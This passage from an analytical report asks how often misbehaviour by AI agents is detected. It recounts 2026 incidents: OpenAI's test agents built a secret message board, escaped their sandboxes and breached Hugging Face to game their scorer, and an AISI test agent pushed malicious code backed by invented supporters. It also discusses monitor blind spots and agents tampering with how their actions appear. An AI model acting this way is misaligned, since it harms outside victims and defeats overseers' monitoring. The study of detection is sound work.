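Part of the difference comes from how the researchers labelled the cases. The destruction of DataTalks.Club's infrastructure is not one of the two cloud cases, presumably because a coding agent did it. Several coding incidents damaged live databases too. Sorting by what the agent damaged would move some cases from programming to infrastructure.

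The amount of use matters as well. The number of cases that a collection should contain is roughly

N·q·p·r

where N is the number of tasks, q is the chance of misbehaviour in each, p is the chance that someone notices it and r is the chance that a noticed case reaches the collection. Programming makes up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's records and about a third of these incidents. The two samples are too different for a precise comparison, but programming's high count clearly need not mean that coding agents misbehave unusually often.

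Suppose customer service agents and server agents each carry out 100,000 tasks. The customer service agents misbehave in 1% of their tasks, people notice 80% of those cases, and 5% of the noticed cases become public, so an incident database gains 40 incidents. The server agents misbehave in 4% of their tasks, but people notice only 10% of those cases, and confidentiality keeps 99% of the noticed cases private. The database gains only four incidents from the server agents, although they misbehaved four times as often.

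A low incident count is more informative about failures that are hard to hide. If agents often brought down large public cloud services, customers would notice and journalists would write about it, so the small number of known cases is some evidence that such outages are uncommon. Still, people can notice an outage without learning its cause. Customers could see that an AWS service had failed, but it was a newspaper report that drew public attention to the agent's alleged role.

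Even conspicuous failures are probably more common than the collections suggest. Wang, Alam and colleagues built offline copies of 96 reported incidents and had five current models attempt the same tasks. Depending on the model, the agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. In the copy of the Replit incident, the agents wiped the live records about half the time. Any company with a similar hazard could have had a similar accident, and smaller companies can often restore a database from a backup without telling anyone.

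Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. In the same collection, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More use, greater public interest or worse behaviour could each explain the rise.

A low count of quiet misbehaviour in incident databases is almost no evidence of how often it happens. If no database contained a case of a server agent widening its own permissions, the true rate could still be one task in ten thousand or one in twenty. But an auditor who found no such change in 300 randomly chosen tasks at one company could use the rule of three to put the rate there below about 1%, provided the auditor would have recognised one.

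## Agents inside AI companies and testing institutes

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for work such as writing code and running experiments. These agents often work with little supervision, the public sees almost nothing of what they do, and there are no customers to complain or post screenshots. But the developer keeps detailed records and can read almost everything afterwards, usually including the model's written reasoning, so it can search for misbehaviour that would never reach an incident database.

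Internal deployment is a demanding test of the inference that misbehaviour goes unnoticed where few people watch, because developers employ people who study misalignment. If their agents can misbehave for weeks before anyone stops them, the hypothetical shop would probably do worse at stopping its own. Good detection at a developer would be weaker evidence about the shop, which has nobody to read its logs.

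New models also work inside the company before anyone else can use them. Whatever the developer's reasons, a model therefore gets its first autonomy where the public is least able to see it misbehave, though the developer may see the misbehaviour very clearly.

Internal agents already do much of the work at some companies. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. As with automatic approvals, the fall could reflect earned trust or habit. The higher success rate doesn't show which, because an agent can finish a task and still do something unwanted along the way.

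Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions by September 2026, according to a company securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who needed half an hour to read one engineer's daily output in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours. Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

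### What OpenAI's monitors found in coding work

No staff could read that much code closely, so developers now use automated monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. One of its strongest models read everything an agent had seen and done during a task, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

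By then, the system had checked tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's steps on a task). It had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. It had flagged every case that employees reported independently, and some that no employee had reported. Agents had sometimes worked around restrictions to finish what a user asked for, but OpenAI had found no sign that they were pursuing longer-term aims of their own.

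These results favour the view that logs can replace people. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the system raised one moderate alert for every 20,000 trajectories, which is few enough for people to investigate every alert.

However, catching every case that staff reported is a fairly easy test, because people mostly report what is easy to see. A subtle case could escape both the staff and the monitor. OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each trajectory to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

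The uncovered 0.1% came mostly from custom or local set-ups. Out of 20 million trajectories, that would be about 20,000. At the average rate, they would contain one case serious enough for a moderate alert, but unusual set-ups may have unusual permissions, so the average rate may not apply to them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. A small group of staff used it under monitoring and saw misbehaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on that misbehaviour and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it.

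When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that cybersecurity tests inside the company had gone badly wrong. The 99.9% figure applied to coding agents, and the monitors had not been running on those tests.

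### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access.

Two months earlier, on 12 May, an agent in training left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. More agents found notes there and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems around that time.

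| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI | Agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet | The message board stayed in use |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | Agents were scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A monitoring alert after the shared service failed | Agents had taken administrator control of the service | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
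| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Someone was inside its systems | Hugging Face locked the intruders out and announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool | Someone was using internal credentials in unusual ways | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff at both companies | Both had found the same stolen credentials | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July |

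Someone at OpenAI noticed the message board only about two weeks after the first note, but the company took another 55 days to connect its agents with an attack on another business. It had three separate warnings during that time.

The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know that the message board existed, although the team in May and the people who investigated the June alert had seen it. Much of the misbehaviour stayed invisible to those leaders even while other employees knew about part of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

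OpenAI's repairs also wiped the message board. The agents built another on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board over the next five days and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

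Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They gained access to its production systems on 11 July and took private data and code over the next two days.

The attack had already slowed when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some external process probably ended those runs. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped them because of the attack.

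On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its agents. Two days later, activity on OpenAI's network triggered an alert. The activity had no apparent connection to Hugging Face, and investigators made the link only when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

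OpenAI might therefore have discovered the attack even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, but the delay would still have been more than a week. Discovery would also have depended on the agents continuing to misbehave inside OpenAI after they had finished with Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no suspicious activity on 19 July to trigger the alarm.

Tips from coworkers are important in uncovering fraud, but they did not help here. The message board had over a thousand agents, many of which might have seen the attack. Some recognised it as unethical and refused to join, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack does not credit any agent with warning a person.

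### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI expanded the monitoring it had in July after the agents breached Hugging Face. The system in place by late August reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and OpenAI says it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the breach.

The claim is plausible because the agents discussed what they were doing very openly in their written reasoning, so a program looking for plans to enter another company's systems would have had a lot to find. But OpenAI's retrospective tests had an advantage that live monitoring lacks, because the company had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of misbehaviour after learning what had happened. A different kind of attack could be harder to recognise.

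Paging somebody earlier would also have helped only if they had acted on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. This may have made it less alarming to them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

After the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff are now supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, staff's uncertainty about the alert would have been enough to stop the June test. The company also now requires this kind of monitoring during training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and it is developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

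The delegation inequality helps to explain why such monitoring was missing. Running a second model over every test takes money and computing time, and before July the known losses from leaving tests unmonitored were small. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding agents, which worked with its staff every day. After the attack, the apparent harm from a failure rose sharply, and OpenAI paused some of its training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

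### The British test of July 2026

A week after OpenAI's announcement, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

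In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused to approve the code.

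AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when general security software flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. On 19 July, OpenAI had needed more than five hours to begin stopping its tests, though it faced a much larger and more confusing intrusion.

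The alert led AISI's staff to one run. They found the other nine by searching the records of the whole exercise with automated scans and expert readers. A count of runs with incidents based only on the alert would have been too low by a factor of ten.

People outside the institute had also seen part of the misbehaviour. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), a third party publicly warned that the code contained malware, and the agent then posted a denial. The warning must therefore have come before AISI shut the agent down. But an outsider would have had little reason to connect the account with a government test. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it announced its breach, because a victim can see an attack clearly without knowing whose agent is behind it.

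Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are hard to generalise because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs, but even if those runs had been independent, the rule of three would rule out only a combined rate above about 7%.

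### Anthropic's search of old records

OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could conceivably have reached the internet. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the company found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

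This is close to the audit that would best test the inference. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, points out that the oldest of the three incidents dated from April. It had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, even though Anthropic had full transcripts and a strong interest in its models' behaviour. Anthropic found the incidents by reading those transcripts.

The search found only six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which counts against the idea that hidden misbehaviour was widespread. Three incidents are too few to measure how good Anthropic's detection had been. Even with a 50% chance of noticing each incident when it happened, the company would have missed all three about one time in eight.

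The search covered only access to real systems, a serious kind of event, so it does not show how often Claude cheated or exceeded its permissions inside the test environment. It is also unclear whether these cases involved misalignment. The models were instructed to solve a hacking exercise and told that it was a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet. A model that believed its targets were fictional would have made what Shah and colleagues call a mistake.

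The Hugging Face attack fits misalignment better. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the activity was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help them and the other agents. AISI has not yet established how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The three disclosures also show how misleading a rising incident count can be. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all announced break-ins or attempted attacks between 21 July and early August, which would have made agents seem to news readers to turn dangerous within a fortnight. But Anthropic's oldest case was from the spring, and it became public in July because another company's announcement had prompted a search.

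### What software noticed and what people noticed

In these cases, the timely automated alerts came from ordinary security and operations tools. They reacted to side effects of the misbehaviour: network scanning, a service that stopped working, an odd use of credentials and unusual data transfers. These tools can't detect whether an agent is doing its assigned task acceptably, so they would probably miss one that cheated quietly with the access it already had.

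Such tools might do better with the hypothetical shop. The alert at OpenAI on 19 July concerned changes and requests involving accounts, and a server agent that widened its own permissions could trigger a similar alert. Somebody would still have to decide whether the change was part of the job. An engineer looking at the alert at three in the morning, with the website working normally, might reach the same conclusion as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

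People were better at working out what the misbehaviour meant, though not reliably. The software maintainer judged a contribution unsafe despite apparent support from other users. Staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and realised that they were investigating the same attack. But people at OpenAI saw the message board twice before the breach and did not recognise how serious it was.

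Complete transcripts revealed far more than the alerts or the people who responded to them. AISI used transcripts to find nine further runs with unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic used them to find its three incidents. OpenAI also reviewed millions of its models' past training and test sessions and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run. That run contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing, so OpenAI had been reinforcing it without noticing.

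All of these searches came too late to help the people whose systems the agents had entered. They also depend on reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained small tests in which agents had altered how their actions appeared. These tests were easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

According to their own reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case of an agent trying to deceive people. OpenAI adds that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is reassuring about July's records but less so about relying on logs in general, because an agent may damage evidence for reasons unrelated to hiding from its overseers.

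### How far these tests resemble ordinary work

OpenAI and AISI had deliberately removed safeguards to measure the most a model could do in an attacker's hands, which filters that block hacking would have hidden. The tasks also called for hacking, so an agent that went too far was extending work it had been assigned. Few agents that manage a shop's servers would be given tasks that could so easily lead to unauthorised hacking.

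ExploitGym made matters worse by including tasks that may have no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents work for much longer than customers can run them, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. At AISI, faulty instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the task's limits. Other agents exceeded the limits even when they had everything they needed.

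Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyberattack filters began attacking real targets. That is a fair criticism of the test's design. AISI had not expected such severe behaviour and admits it was slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

Some of OpenAI's internal tests lacked safeguards that it provides with its products, and OpenAI measured how much this mattered. Giving its models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A separate reviewing model that OpenAI offers with its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested.

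Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many attacks if enough agents are running. Suppose 2% of agents attack outside systems in a permissive test. A hundredfold reduction leaves 0.02%, or 200 attacks in a million equally tempting tasks. Ordinary tasks are much less tempting, so the real number should be far lower, but nobody has measured it.

These incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how well misbehaviour is detected, because the security tools, on-call staff and lines of communication were real, and most companies would have weaker versions of all three. Permissive conditions are also fairly normal in AI research. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses for customers, so the newest models regularly run with the fewest protections where outsiders can see them least.

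The incidents only partly support the forecast that agents gain autonomy first where their misbehaviour is least visible. OpenAI gave its agents freedom because the test required it, and no one had concluded from a lack of complaints that the agents were safe. But AISI had allowed earlier models internet access in such tests and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as agents became more capable. The access had caused no known trouble, and leaving it in place was close to treating that as evidence that it was safe.

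### What outsiders could check

The first demands for more information came within days. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted a fuller account of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, about five weeks after it admitted responsibility.

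OpenAI also let in independent investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

The original plan was to spend two days on about 285 transcripts. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back twice, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators substantially revised their findings after each return. A shorter investigation would have produced a less accurate report that looked just as independent.

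The records were too long to read by hand in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on reading the message board. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. It had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

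OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. The investigation did not cover the earlier trouble in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, the quality of its safeguards or how well it had handled the warnings. As a result, no outsider has confirmed the history of detection in the table above, or OpenAI's statement that current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning.

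OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they mention one such redaction, about how the main model was trained and used. This arrangement is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it leaves readers without a fact that could help explain the attack and perhaps help them judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way.

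The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious to independent investigation, or at least independent review. METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. AISI has said that it intends to have METR review AISI's own incident too, though the scope was still under discussion when AISI published its account.

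Outside evaluators cannot always publish what a company shows them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The assessment did not cover misbehaviour, but evidence about an agent's failures can reveal just as much about how a company trains its models.

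### Whether to keep the strongest models inside

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain in internal tests.

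The case for keeping such models internal is that fewer people can misuse them and the developer can withdraw them quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, without interrupting any customer's service. But on 29 July it found another version from the same family still running.

Anthropic responded to the Axios report by saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Hugging Face had no opportunity to test the model beforehand or prepare for what it could do.

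Keeping models inside AI companies would also remove the users and other affected people who discover most of the known misbehaviour. When a model has a million users, any of them can post what they see, and they have no obligation to the developer. If only a few hundred employees use it, the developer's monitors have to find almost all the misbehaviour, and the developer decides how much to disclose.

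## Past automated failures that went unnoticed

AI agents have worked largely unattended for only a year or two, so it is too early to know how their longest-hidden failures will end. Other automated systems have run for decades. Inquiries and engineers have traced some of their failures from the original fault to its discovery, including years when nobody noticed or nobody acted.

### An expected output stopped

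Doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used a records system that reminded them of tests their patients needed. One reminder concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often causes thyroid problems. If a patient had taken it for at least a year and had no thyroid test in the past year, the system suggested one. In November 2009, staff changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but the rule behind the reminder still looked for 40.

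*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the fault had no visible effect at first. Existing patients kept the old code, so doctors still saw their reminders. New patients had the new code, but their reminders weren't due until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. Over the whole period, the system produced 23,519 reminders, compared with the 33,293 predicted by a statistical model, a shortfall of about eight a day out of 28.

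The fault went unnoticed for 39 months, until Adam Wright happened to choose this reminder as an example while demonstrating the system in February 2013. The reminder failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it, and staff fixed the rule the next day.

Wright and colleagues then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active reminders and saw that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had disappeared for 850 days between 2009 and 2011. Somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, probably while trying to edit a different one, and had left the values blank, so no child could meet them. The system failed to show doctors about 177,000 reminders, though several could have been for the same child. The reminders for children aged one, three and four still worked, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

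Nobody noticed the lead fault while it lasted. Someone removed the stray conditions in 2011, again without recording the change, and the reminder had been working for more than a year when the researchers saw the gap. The hospital's records were little help in explaining it. Staff had to update the change log themselves, and it had no entry for that rule since 2006. A bug in the automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the edits, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes. Any plan to replace human observers with logs has to allow for faults in the logs.

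False reminders at the same hospital lasted days or weeks. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a cholesterol test. Many users reported the problem immediately. Another fault made the system recommend drugs such as aspirin for heart patients who already took them. Users complained almost at once, but the fault lasted 19 days because the staff had trouble finding its cause. The doctors were evidently willing to report mistakes, but they could hardly report a missing reminder if they didn't know it was due.

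Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. All but two had experienced a malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine from testing and six from performance reports. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the survey could cover only malfunctions that somebody had found. A hospital that relies on its users will probably hear about most of the reminders that appear wrongly but few of those that fail to appear.

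If a security agent wrongly dismissed every alert of one type, the failure would closely resemble the lead fault. Analysts would still see the other alerts and have no particular reason to suspect that any were missing.

### A failure that shrank when people examined it

First estimates of a hidden failure can also be much too high, as they were for England's breast-screening programme. The programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a scan every three years. In May 2018, the health secretary told Parliament that some women had missed their final invitation because of a computer fault. Cancer Research UK's *450,000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) gives the official estimates at the time, which were that the fault had affected 450,000 women since 2009 and may have shortened the lives of 135 to 270 of them.

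The estimated number of women who had missed a final breast screening invitation fell to 195,565 in June 2018 and later to about 122,000. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that most of these women had probably not missed an invitation. Since the late 1980s, the programme had selected women by year of birth, so many received their last invitation at 67. A document from November 2013 said women should be invited until they turned 71. In the Review's view, the people who wrote that document misunderstood how the programme worked. In 2018, officials checked nine years of invitations against it, including four years before it was written.

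The Review found that about 5,000 women had missed an invitation, compared with the roughly 450,000 first announced. Staff had made errors with two complicated computer systems, and some screening units had fallen so far behind schedule that women became too old for screening before they were invited. The software for AgeX, a trial of screening at other ages, also wrongly excluded a small number of women. The University of Oxford trial team says the only relevant software error occurred in July 2016 and rejects the claim that there was one in 2009.

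In 2016, a new computer system gave Public Health England, which helped run the programme, national data for the first time. Officials were using the data to check whether certain units had stopped inviting women under 50 when they noticed that the trial's software was excluding some women aged 69. The old performance reports could not have revealed this. They gave the age range as 50 to 70 without making clear whether that included a woman of 70 and a half, and the missing women were too few to affect the annual totals.

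An audit of agents could go wrong in the same way. If the hypothetical shop never wrote down which permissions its server agent may have, one auditor could find 50 violations in its logs and another none.

A more recent screening failure lasted longer. According to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a problem with how patients were registered at doctors' practices had kept some people from receiving screening invitations since 2008. In the summer of 2024, a small number of people told the health service they had not been invited, and investigators found the cause that December. NHS England (2025) put the number affected at 5,261. About ten of them may have died from a relevant cancer, though the BBC's *Thousands miss NHS screenings due to admin error* says it is unclear whether screening would have prevented any of the deaths.

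These patients show that people can notice that something is missing if they know what to expect. But a failure that affected thousands of them still went on for 16 years before their complaints led to an investigation.

### The displays looked normal

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US accident report.

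The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after departure, according to a letter from the NTSB. Without a satellite signal, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from a ship's speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current while the displays still showed the ship on its planned course.

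The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. Another NTSB letter describes how the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away. But once the GPS unit was using dead reckoning too, the two estimates shared the same error and stayed close together, so the alarm never sounded in more than 33 hours.

The officers' checks had the same weakness. Every hour, they marked the ship's GPS position on a chart. When the captain came to the bridge, he looked at the chart and at a radar display that also relied on the GPS position, so each check appeared to confirm the others.

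Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, provided an independent check on the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the positions about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was already about 14 miles off course by 17:00, so his account is hard to reconcile with the grounding.

Lookouts reported warning signs, first a yellow light and then several high red lights, but the second officer took no action and nobody told the captain. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, he also took no action when a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead". The officers used Loran-C to establish their true position only after the ship had hit the bottom. The NTSB blamed poor training, poor design and overreliance on automation, often called automation complacency.

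Normal-looking displays also contributed to the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. A program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, gave operators visible and audible signals of events on the grid, according to IT World Canada. The program failed that afternoon without warning. With no working alarms, the control room could look as if nothing was wrong, and the operators did not realise how badly their system was deteriorating. The blackout affected 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004).

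Recognizing the problem earlier could have made a great difference. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The company had some information to act on. One of its operators was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for help to raise the voltage, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*.

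Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the software. The Register reports that the Task Force's final report listed the silent alarm failure among the direct causes. NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. Both accounts can be right. The software failed silently, but a company can have its alarm program send a regular signal that it is working, so that operators notice when the signal stops.

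The grounding and the blackout exposed their causes within two days because ships and power grids have physical limits. A server agent's widened permissions might never cause a comparable accident.

### Officials did not believe the people harmed

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system, in British branches in 1999. The faulty software showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible for them. The Irish Times' *UK Post Office scandal report finds dozens contemplated suicide over their experiences* (2025) reports that the Post Office wrongly accused more than 1,000 of these people of taking money. Some went to prison. A public inquiry concluded that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives, according to STV News' *Post Office Inquiry*.

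Branch operators could see the shortfalls, and many knew that they had taken nothing. Some senior people at the Post Office also knew that Horizon had bugs. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), the inquiry's chairman found that they nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The High Court overturned that position only in December 2019, after former operators sued.

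An operator could examine only one branch's accounts, where a software error and a dishonest employee might leave similar traces. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could much more easily compare branches and see a pattern. But to act on it, the Post Office would have had to admit that it had accused innocent people. The errors were visible, under the definition used for agents, to some people who could act on them, but that wasn't enough to make them act.

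Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the agency was under severe financial pressure. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system, decided fraud cases without human review. Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in that period. A review of some of the decisions found that 93% of those examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud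 determination cases* (2017).

Officials had seen the large number of fraud findings as a success. Three days after full automation ended, Michigan Public (2015) reported that officials believed MiDAS was saving money and catching fraud, and that claimants' lawyers had complained about it. False accusations made the system look more productive, so the agency could see little in its own figures to suggest a fault.

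Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the agency failed to give proper notice in 2014, which prevented people accused of fraud from appealing in time. Only 8% of the appeals they did bring ended with a finding of fraud. An official who counted the appeals without reading the results might therefore have thought the system accurate when something was badly wrong.

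Errors were less common but still frequent when staff were involved. The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases in which staff had taken some part, and it reversed about 47.5% of those it examined in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The comparison with 93% is only rough because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

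MiDAS gives some historical support to the delegation inequality, because the agency gained from automation while claimants bore most of the losses from its mistakes. But the people accused could easily see the accusations. The case therefore suggests that organisations may automate carelessly where the people harmed have little power, which is a different claim from the forecast that agents gain autonomy first where few people are watching.

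### No component reported an error

A computer processor with a slight defect can return the wrong answer to a calculation and keep running. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes such faults in Facebook's data centres. The processor's own error reporting does not register them, so they first appear as lost data or strange behaviour in some application. Engineers can then take months to trace the problem to a single chip.

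*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that silent corruption affected about one machine in 1,000 at Meta. At that rate, someone who tested 300 machines chosen at random would have a 74% chance of finding no faulty one. Meta instead ran a large library of tests across hundreds of thousands of machines. Dixit and colleagues conclude that testing is not enough and that software must also tolerate wrong results, which it can do, for example, by repeating an important calculation on another machine.

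Stored data can also change without anyone noticing. The same collection cites a study by the storage company NetApp that covered 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. It found over 400,000 cases in which data no longer matched its checksum, a short number calculated from the data when the system saved it. The controllers managing the drives missed 30,000 of these, or about 7.5%. The system found them only because it periodically reread old data to look for errors. Without these checks, the company would have recorded fewer errors even though more of its files were corrupted.

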